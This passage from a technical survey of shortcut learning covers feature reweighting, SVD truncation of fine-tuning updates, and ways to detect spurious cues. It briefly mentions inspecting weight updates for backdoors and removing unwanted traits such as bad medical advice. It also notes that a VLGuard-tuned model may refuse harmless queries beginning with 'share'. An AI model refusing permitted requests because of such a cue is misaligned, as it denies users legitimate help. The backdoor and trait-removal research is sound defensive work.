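Full fine-tuning made the three smaller models rely on the tokens much less than LoRA with rank 1 did, and about as much as LoRA with rank 64 or somewhat less. It made the two larger models rely on them more than LoRA did at either rank. This comparison is rough because the full fine-tuning results don't state the number of inserted tokens. A fair comparison would also have to tune each method separately, since He and colleagues found that LoRA is much more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings.

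The training objective may also matter. Mateos Salles used LoRA to fine-tune CLIP on images with inserted visual cues, such as coloured patches, and found that the model largely avoided relying on these cues when it was still trained to match images with captions, its original task. The proposed reason is that the captions contain no information about the patches and so act as a fixed reference point. This seems incomplete, because a patch that appears with only one class also helps to predict the right caption.

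## Where the shortcut is stored, and repairs made after training

A model that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight in the answer. In the second case, changing how the model combines its existing features could repair it after training. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that such models often do learn the core feature, with some clear exceptions.

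### Core features in models that rely on a shortcut

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then gave these networks the grey-background test described earlier.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
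|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row had no birds on the wrong background, and the network misclassified most of the worst group in ordinary images. It did about as well as the other networks on images with the backgrounds removed. The results were similar when the networks classified the background and the bird was the shortcut. With a 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy in that task was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without birds.

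Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and adds the results in the last layer, where a strong background score can outweigh a correct bird score.

However, the bird features may come from pretraining. A new head trained on balanced data reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy using ImageNet features, with no fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the network on the skewed data first raised this to 92.9%. When the network started from random weights instead, accuracy was only 53.9%, probably because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images. Fine-tuning therefore mostly preserved useful features that the pretrained network already had.

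CelebA, the celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, gives better evidence that a network can learn core features from skewed data. A new head reached 73.1% on frozen ImageNet features, 85.0% on a network trained from random weights, and 88.3% on a network that was pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### When decoding fails

Grey backgrounds are an imperfect test because a network may treat the blank area itself as evidence for one class. A more direct test is to train a logistic regression classifier on the network's features, using data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. If this classifier is accurate even where the shortcut and the label disagree, the network's features contain information about the core feature.

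Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Dominoes, a set of images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, and it determines the label. The top digit is the shortcut, and it agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The networks started from random weights, so pretraining could not explain the results.

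With a 100% correlation, every network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Decoding still gave high accuracy for 7 versus 9 and for coat versus dress, but failed for car versus truck. With a 95% or 99% correlation, decoding worked on all three datasets, and its accuracy almost matched that of networks trained without the shortcut.

As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone and then decoded the bottom half, which it had never seen. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits (7 versus 9), 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles, so features that distinguish 0 from 1 also help distinguish a coat from a dress. At 100% correlation, decoding clearly beat this control only for the digits, where it reached 99%. The high accuracy for the clothes therefore does not show that the network learned anything about clothes from the training labels.

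Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded if the correlation is below 100% or if the core feature is not too much more complex than the shortcut. This is consistent with gradient starvation. With no minority examples, a network that already fits the labels using the shortcut receives little gradient for learning to tell cars from trucks.

Decoding can also get worse gradually as the correlation gets stronger. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy after decoding was 93.8% with an 80% correlation, 91.6% with 95%, 80.4% with 99.5% and 77.3% with 100%. Before decoding, the networks for the 99.5% and 100% correlations had both scored 0%.

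Noise in the core feature is another obstacle. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network in which the label equals the core input plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. In training, the shortcut input equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. In the test data, it is only noise. The training loss is lowest when the core feature's share of the weight is

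$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

and the shortcut gets the rest. Suppose the core input has variance 1 and the network has room for one feature, which must mix the two inputs in these proportions. If $\eta_c^2 = 0.01$ and $\eta_s^2 = 0.04$, the mixture is 80% core and 20% shortcut. Retraining the head on test data can only rescale this mixture, but the resulting error is just 1.25 times the lowest possible. If the two variances are swapped, the mixture is 20% core and 80% shortcut. The head must then amplify a weak core signal, which also amplifies the shortcut's noise, and the error is about 4.4 times the lowest possible.

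Ye and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with this pattern for wider networks. In experiments, fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on Dominoes improved its features when the core noise was smaller than the shortcut noise and made them worse when it was larger. Waterbirds is a favourable case by this measure, since the bird always determines the label and the background mismatches the label 5% of the time. Real datasets with doubtful labels may be less favourable.

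### Retraining the last layer

If the features are good and the head weights them badly, replacing the head should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues named this repair deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and randomly draw the same number from every other group.
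3. Compute the features of these examples with the feature extractor frozen, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an $\ell_1$ penalty).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random draws and average the ten heads.

The $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters on Waterbirds, where the balanced set has about 500 images but the network has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by training on half of the held-out data and testing on the other half.

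The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO directly optimizes performance on the worst group, so it needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
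| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR did about as well as Group DRO using far fewer group labels. It lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points on three datasets and by less than 1 point on MultiNLI. These averages estimate ID accuracy, so the drop is the ID accuracy lost by giving up the shortcut.

Retraining more of the network did not help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last residual block as well gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6%. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on that set gave 89.3%, still below DFR.

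The new head needs examples that were not used to train the feature extractor. When the balanced examples came from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, well below the figures in the table. A likely reason is that the network memorised minority examples by details unique to each one. The features of a memorised example already indicate the right label, so the new head can classify it correctly without reducing the shortcut's weight.

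Another experiment supports this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the feature extractor's training data and used them only to train the head. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, even though the feature extractor was trained on fewer groups.

The group balance of the held-out set matters most in last-layer retraining. Earlier work had found that retraining helps even when the held-out set is a random part of the skewed training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this was due to neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point. Held-out examples do not collapse, so they might produce a better head. But on four benchmarks, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training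 time. Retraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but brought no improvement over ERM when the balance was the same.

Hill and colleagues also explain why some variants work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

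where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the right answer, $\beta_y$ corrects for the size of the class and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets about 55 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. The examples that the ERM model gets wrong come disproportionately from minority groups, so the weights roughly balance the groups. DFR, which uses the true group labels, still performs best.

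Last-layer retraining has less effect on a bias the network acquired over a long pretraining. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 classifies by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset without the usual textures. This raised the share classified by shape to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained only on the stylised images classified by shape in 81.4% of cases and had an ImageNet accuracy of 60.3%.

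### Objections from medical images

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes DFR as assuming that the feature extractor still learns the causal features and that the head overweights the confounding one. DFR also needs these features to be separate enough for a new head to use the causal features without the confounding one.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but no malignant lesion did. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches into images of malignant lesions in the validation and test sets.

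| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, which uses whichever group is worst after retraining (here, benign lesions without a patch), it rose only to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

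These figures are weak evidence about the shortcut itself. Before retraining, the network was about equally accurate on malignant images with and without a patch. If it had relied heavily on the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have been much less accurate on the patched images. The training set had 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, so the low accuracy on malignant lesions may come mainly from class imbalance. Balancing the classes would correct this and could also explain the drop on benign lesions. After retraining, a patch made the network more accurate on malignant images, possibly because the new head learned to recognise traces of the pasting, which occur only in malignant images.

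The more important objection is that a new head can change the weight of a feature that responds to both the patch and the lesion, but cannot separate its two parts. Le and colleagues used activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a feature responds to, and found some features that responded mainly to the patch and others that responded only to the lesion. DFR gave the patch features they examined a weight of zero. But it kept some mixed features, which responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch when there was one.

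DFR set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. An $\ell_1$ penalty will discard many features anyway when there are only 240 held-out images, so some of those features may still have been relevant. Le and colleagues also warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces much of this mixing to the averaging step just before the head in convolutional networks. At that point the network has a map for each feature, with one value for each region of the image, and it averages each map into a single number. Responses to the lesion and the patch occupy different regions of the map, but the average combines them. The paper proposes using a weighted average instead and retraining the weights together with the head, so that the network can ignore some regions before it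 combines them.

### Singular components of the weight update

If fine-tuning a language model stored the shortcut in an identifiable part of the weight update $\Delta W$, someone could remove that part and keep the rest.

The usual way to divide such a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

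Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, each $u_i$ is a direction in its output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them. For an input $x$, component $i$ adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top x) u_i$ to the output. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$.

Suppose a layer has a core input and a shortcut input, and fine-tuning has connected each to its own output:

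$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger component carries the response to the core feature, and dropping the smaller one removes the response to the shortcut. If the 3 and the 1 were swapped, the same operation would remove the response to the core feature instead.

If both inputs fed the same output, the update would be the single row (3, 1). Its only component, with $\sigma_1 \approx 3.16$ and $v_1 \approx (0.95, 0.32)$, contains both features, so SVD could not separate them. SVD therefore isolates a shortcut only if the shortcut uses different directions from the task. The shortcut's place among the components, ordered by singular value, depends on its strength relative to the task.

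### Dropping the small components

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the small components of the fine-tuning update. They fully fine-tuned three instruction-tuned language models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B) on four text classification tasks. The shortcut is identity terms in CivilComments and word overlap in MultiNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (recognising paraphrased questions). For each weight matrix, they kept the largest 5% to 90% of the components and added the truncated update back to the pretrained weights.

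They measured the gap between majority and minority accuracy on test sets with balanced groups. For each of the 12 pairs of model and dataset, they then chose the truncation that reduced the gap most while costing less than 2 points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MultiNLI to 68% for the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments, and 11 of the 12 exceeded 30%. The chosen truncations kept only 5% to 20% of the components. (The abstract reports a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but 68% is only about a threefold reduction.)

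The amount of truncation was selected to keep the loss under 2 points, so the small loss is not independent evidence that the method preserves performance. The selection also used the group-balanced evaluation data. Truncation itself needs no labels, but choosing how much to truncate requires either group labels or a guess.

Balanced accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy on ID data falls. Suppose a model scores 90% on the majority and 70% on the minority, and truncation changes these to 85% and 75%. Balanced accuracy stays at 80% and the gap between the groups halves, but on data that are 95% majority examples, accuracy falls from 89% to 84.5%.

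Sun and Troitskii ran three controls on CivilComments. When they kept the smallest components instead of the largest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping random components gave results in between, so the order of the components matters, at least for accuracy. LoRA with ranks from 16 to 256 did not reproduce the benefit either. At low ranks it sometimes had a smaller gap, but only because it had learned the task less well.

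These controls do not show whether truncation targets the shortcut or partly undoes the fine-tuning. The update is not close to low-rank, since 73% to 78% of its components are needed to account for 90% of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Because the components are ordered by size, the largest 20% account for at most about 70% of the energy. Truncation therefore removes a substantial part of the update and moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. Keeping the same number of random components removes even more, so the comparison is not equal. A better control would shrink the whole update, as WiSE-FT does, to the size of the truncated one. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that partial reversion may explain some of their results.

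The location of the effect within the network also varied. For the smallest model on CivilComments, truncating only the MLP layers, or only the second half of the network, achieved much of the full reduction, but none of the subsets tested did so for the 7B model on the same data.

### The injected marker

In a further test, Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker before every negative film review in the IMDB training set but none of the positive ones. They then tested the smallest Qwen model on reviews in which the marker was equally common in both classes. The pretrained model scored about 88% with almost no gap. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy to about 51% and widened the gap to 83 points. As they dropped more components, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. With 5% of the components left, accuracy was 87% and the gap was about 4 points.

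Sun and Troitskii reason that the marker was the only thing to learn, so the whole update encodes it and truncation can help only by returning the model to its pretrained state. This explanation seems incomplete. The reviews still expressed sentiment, although the marker alone was enough to fit every label. Truncation also leaves the largest components untouched. Keeping 5% of a matrix with 1,000 components preserves the 50 largest. If one of those had carried the response to the marker, the shortcut should have survived.

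### A theorem about the largest component

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They study LoRA fine-tuning on data that carry an unwanted latent factor, such as a persona or a political slant, alongside the task. They prove that, under three assumptions, this factor appears in the largest component of $\Delta W$.

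The proof treats $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients from $N$ training examples, and splits each gradient into a part for the unwanted factor and a part for the task. The assumptions are:

- **Coherence.** The unwanted part has the same direction in every example, $\alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$, and only its size $\alpha_i$ varies, with mean $\bar\alpha$.
- **Task complexity.** The average task gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about equally over $r_T$ components, so none of them is larger than $\|\mu_T\|/\sqrt{r_T}$. Individual examples vary around this average with a variance of at most $\tau^2$.
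- **Surprise.** The unwanted part is much larger than the average task gradient, $\bar\alpha \gg \|\mu_T\|$, and much larger than the sampling noise, $\tau/\sqrt{N}$. The argument for this is that the pretrained model did not expect the factor to accompany the task, so learning the association requires a large change.

Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the directions of the largest component, and let $q = |u_S^\top u_1|\,|v_S^\top v_1|$ measure how well they match the unwanted factor. An exact match gives $q = 1$. The theorem limits how far $q$ can fall short of this:

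$$1 - q \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose the dataset is large enough to ignore the last term and the task has 16 components. If the unwanted part is five times as large as the average task gradient, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9. If the two are equally large, the guaranteed match falls to 0.5. If they are equally large and the task has only four components, it falls to zero, so the theorem is uninformative.

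The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1$ is the largest value of $u^\top \Delta W v$ over all unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Substituting $u_S$ and $v_S$ shows that $\sigma_1$ is at least $N\bar\alpha$ minus a small contribution from the task. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ were far from $u_S$ and $v_S$, the unwanted factor would contribute less than $N\bar\alpha$, and the task is spread too thinly to make up the difference. So $u_1$ and $v_1$ must be close to $u_S$ and $v_S$. An extension covers factors that occupy several components.

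Much of the conclusion follows from the surprise assumption, which makes the unwanted part large from the start. Its practical relevance depends on how often real shortcuts meet that condition. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the components in two fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models. The largest component accounted for 60.2% of the variance in the model trained on bad medical advice and 63.4% in the one trained on right-leaning financial advice. On average, it was 2.3 times as large as the next component in the first model and 2.8 times as large in the second. These results show that one component dominates, but they don't establish what it represents.

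The evidence on what $u_1 v_1^\top$ represents is indirect. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from the start and removed each gradient's component along $u_1 v_1^\top$, the models showed much less of the unwanted trait and kept most of their task performance.

### Reconciling the two results

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the order of the components.

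| | Sun and Troitskii | Gilligan-Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Full | LoRA, rank 16 or 32 |
| Tasks | Text classification | Writing insecure code, giving medical or financial advice |
| Unwanted feature | A cue in the input that predicts the label | A trait shared by the training texts |
| Frequency | Agrees with the label in most examples | Present in all or most examples |
| Evidence on location | Effect of dropping small components | A proof, and the effect of blocking the largest component |

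The results need not conflict on the four ordinary classification tasks. A pretrained language model may already associate word overlap with similar meaning, so this shortcut would not be surprising in the theorem's sense. The theorem would then not apply, and the shortcut could be weaker than the task.

The shortcut based on the injected marker nearly disappeared when only the largest 5% of the components remained. This is harder to explain, because the marker was new to the model, always looked the same and perfectly predicted the label, so one would expect a large and coherent response. The earlier experiments with inserted tokens also show that a rank-1 update can be enough to learn such a cue. Full fine-tuning may spread the response over many components when nothing restricts it to a few.

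Other work suggests that full fine-tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the largest components of the weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. In released instruction-tuned models, these included solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on this method and examines the largest components for signs of a backdoor, a planted response to a trigger. But a new behaviour can be either the intended task or a shortcut, and these findings do not show which has the larger component when both are present.

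Where the shortcut is stored may also depend on how long the model has trained. The theorem treats the average gradient as constant, but a shortcut's gradient shrinks once the model has learned it. In the two-feature example, the shortcut weight was 4.5 times the core weight after one step, but after 600 steps the core weight was about five times the shortcut weight. If something similar happens in large models, the shortcut could be in the largest component early in training and in a smaller one later.

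To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same shortcut in the same dataset and fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, some fully and others with LoRA at several ranks. They would vary how often the shortcut holds and save the weights at several points in training. They could then remove components of each weight update in bands, such as the largest one, the next nine and the smallest half, and measure accuracy in each group. They would compare each result with that of an update shrunk uniformly to the same size, to distinguish the effect of removing particular components from that of moving the weights back toward the pretrained model.

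Researchers could also locate the shortcut directly. They would add the marker to a text, or rewrite the text in the unwanted style, and measure how the input to each layer changes. Comparing that change with the directions $v_i$ would show which components respond to it. If, at every stage of training, the shortcut were in the largest component under LoRA but spread across components under full fine-tuning, the training method would explain the disagreement. If its position changed with the strength of the correlation or the length of training under both methods, a repair could not safely rely on a fixed rule about large or small components.

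## How to detect reliance on a shortcut

Two decision rules can get different scores on a test only if the test contains inputs on which they give different answers. For any two models $f$ and $g$, the ID accuracies therefore differ by at most the share of ID inputs on which the models disagree:

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(g)| \;\le\; P_{\text{ID}}\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big)$$

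This is why relying on the background lowers ID accuracy on Waterbirds by at most five points, a loss that a developer could easily blame on difficult photographs. On VLGuard, there can be no loss at all, because a model that refuses harmful queries and also anything that begins with "share" gives the same answers as the intended model on every VLGuard query.

### Test sets that break a suspected correlation

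The most direct test uses data in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label, such as HANS or the balanced Waterbirds test set. Someone must first suspect the cue and then find or build labelled examples in which it fails, so unsuspected shortcuts can go unnoticed. The test measures accuracy for each group, which can show a large loss but not its cause.

General OOD test sets do not solve this problem, because a shortcut may still work on them. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found that this happens with shortcuts based on cues that people cannot easily see. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions, known as its frequencies. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of the frequency shortcuts in the study correspond to textures.

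The search first divides the frequencies into large patches and draws many random selections, each with 60% of the patches. It filters training images to leave only the selected frequencies, and keeps the selections with the lowest loss on each class. It then repeats this with smaller patches inside the best selections. After six rounds, about $0.6^6$, or 5%, of the frequencies remain.

For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the search took about 220 hours on one GPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which tested one frequency at a time, would have taken 8,500 hours. On a ten-class subset, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the earlier method found them for two, probably because frequencies often matter only in combination.

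A class counts as a shortcut class if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images after filtering. The table compares these classes with the rest, across four networks.

| Test images | Accuracy on shortcut classes, compared with other classes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 (collected in the same way) | Higher |
| ImageNet-C (added noise, blur or weather effects) | Higher |
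| ImageNet with small adversarial changes | Higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | About the same |
| ImageNet-R (cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions) | Lower |

Noise and adversarial changes leave most of the texture in place, so the shortcut still helps. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would conclude that the network is most robust on exactly the classes where it has a shortcut. (These networks are ImageNet classifiers without further fine-tuning, but fine-tuning often starts from features like theirs.)

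The comparison is between different classes, and those with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise. A network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies may also use other features. CCT, a compact transformer, did so even though it had the most shortcut classes of the four networks. It scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

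The most extreme case was the class "window screen", for which a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary images and 94% of the filtered ones. This might mean that the network relies on a texture and that the rest of the image interferes with detecting it. But filtering may also make many objects look like a mesh, and the 94% does not measure how often the network predicts "window screen" for filtered images of other classes.

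### Paired edits

A paired edit changes only the suspected feature and leaves the right answer as it was. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the edited one and $k$ the label that goes with the feature. The effect of removing the feature is

$$\Delta p = p(k \mid x') - p(k \mid x)$$

If the model ignores the feature, the average of $\Delta p$ should be close to zero. A paired edit compares each example with itself, so differences in difficulty between groups cannot explain the result. The VLGuard test that reworded harmless queries to begin with "Share" was a paired edit that measured refusals instead of probabilities.

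This test requires knowing which feature to edit and having an accurate way to edit it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a model's predictions over several edited versions of an input. The method assumes that the user already knows the shortcut and its possible values, and the paper acknowledges that its assumptions about the editor's accuracy may fail in practice.

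*DynaCF* (2026) works on reward models, which score a language model's answers. It edits surface cues in the answers, such as length, and automatically rejects any edited answer that is empty, matches the original exactly, or shares too few tokens with it. In some domains, it also rejects edits that change the numbers. The required overlap is higher for mathematics and code, where a small edit can make a right answer wrong.

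These checks catch crude failures, but an edit that only inserted "not" would probably pass. When no valid edit remains, *DynaCF* gives the example a shortcut sensitivity of zero. A zero can therefore mean either that the edits had no effect or that no valid edits were left to test.

### Weak models as detectors

Another approach is to check whether a very simple model does well on a task that is supposed to be hard. If it does, the data may contain a shortcut. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained a small and a large network on image datasets with and without a planted shortcut. In a dataset of coloured digits, the colour indicated the digit. In a stylised version of Tiny ImageNet, each of the 200 classes had its own artistic style. They tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on.

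| Dataset | Small network | Large network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 |
| Ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 |
| Stylised Tiny ImageNet | 70.1% | 88.0% | 17.9 |
| Ordinary Tiny ImageNet | 8.5% | 41.4% | 32.9 |

Dagaev and colleagues treat a small difference in accuracy between the small and large networks as a warning of a shortcut. The warning was justified for the coloured digits, since the large network's accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. But no single threshold works for all four datasets, because the difference is larger on stylised Tiny ImageNet, which has a shortcut, than on ordinary digits, which have none by design. For stylised Tiny ImageNet, the small network's score is more informative, because a network with one convolutional layer should not reach 70% on a 200-class task.

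The tester therefore needs some idea of how well a weak model should perform. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure is guaranteed to select a suitable small network. A network that is too capable will learn legitimate features, and one that is too weak will miss complicated shortcuts.

The small network can also be used to identify individual images that contain a shortcut. In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues added a short coloured line to 30% of the training images for pairs of object classes. They tried to identify the marked images from a network's confidence in the right label. This method classified 91.5% of images correctly with the small network and 70.0% with a ResNet-56. The ResNet-56 result is no better than calling every image unmarked, probably because the large network had learned the ordinary images as well.

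A weak model can indicate that a dataset may contain a shortcut, but it does not identify the shortcut or show whether a particular fine-tuned model uses it. Hypothesis-only classifiers for natural language inference have the same limitations, although they do show which part of the input contains the cue.

### Inferring groups from errors

A model's errors can suggest groups that nobody has labelled. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a set of examples whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount. The slice should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Finding an error slice requires labelled data from outside the training set, because a deep network often fits its training data too well to make informative errors there.

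According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods cluster the errors by image similarity and then try to describe each cluster, but the clusters are often incoherent. Newer methods use a multimodal model to tag every image with visual attributes, then look for tags with many errors. This gives each slice a description from the start, but limits the search to attributes the tagging model can name.

A slice can also be too broad to use. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that the top slice from DOMINO, a clustering method, contained 64% of the tested model's false negatives. Such a slice shows little more than that the model makes errors. A slice-finding method's success on the usual benchmarks also may not carry over to other data, because those benchmarks mostly contain simplified correlations, such as those in Waterbirds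 and CelebA (Zhang et al., 2025, *GH-ESD*).

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the inferred groups into the classifier. They train a network and divide each class into the examples the network got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The network then learns to predict both class and difficulty, so a two-class task has four outputs. They can repeat the split, and they use the lowest accuracy across the inferred groups to decide when to stop, so the procedure needs no group labels.

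The method assumes that the first network mostly follows the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the network's answer matches the shortcut feature with probability $1-\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the share of minority examples among the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.1, their share of the errors falls to 32%. A network trained until it fits every example, like one of the Waterbirds runs described earlier, has no training errors to split. Garg and colleagues also note that the method fails when the minority's features are easy to learn.

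On Waterbirds, the "hard landbird" output received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the "easy landbird" output received 92.3% of landbirds on land. The hard group could still contain many landbirds on land, because they are far more common in the training set. In data with the same proportions, the hard output would receive about 151 of the 184 landbirds on water, while about 269 landbirds on land would go to outputs other than the easy one. If most of those went to the hard output, they would outnumber the landbirds on water there.

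The next table compares worst-group accuracy with that of other methods, two of which use group labels. Most figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. GEORGE clusters a trained network's features, and ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. In the rare-digit task, the network separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data contain few 8s.

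| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits (5 classes) | Rare digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% | 96.8% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | – | 97.1% |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.4% | 95.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | – | 96.7% |
| Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% | 93.7% |

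On Waterbirds and CelebA, the new method closes about 90% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. It does not help on the rare-digit task, where ERM already did well. The best method without group labels varies by dataset, and a developer without them cannot easily tell which method to trust.

### UNMASK

Error-based groups have no names, while paired edits need a named feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, connect the two stages by having a language model propose named patterns in text and then testing them with edits. The procedure has five steps:

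1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it suggests up to five surface patterns, each with a short Python expression that is true or false for any text.
2. **Repair.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each expression against its results on the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. The program then merges near-duplicates.
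3. **Test the data.** The program measures how strongly each pattern goes with each label, using an odds ratio. A value of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present. The association must be significant after a correction for the number of tests, and again on a held-out 30% of the examples. The ten best patterns continue.
4. **Screen the model.** Among examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, the model must predict that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
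5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The Python expression confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the intended one. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of its usual label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

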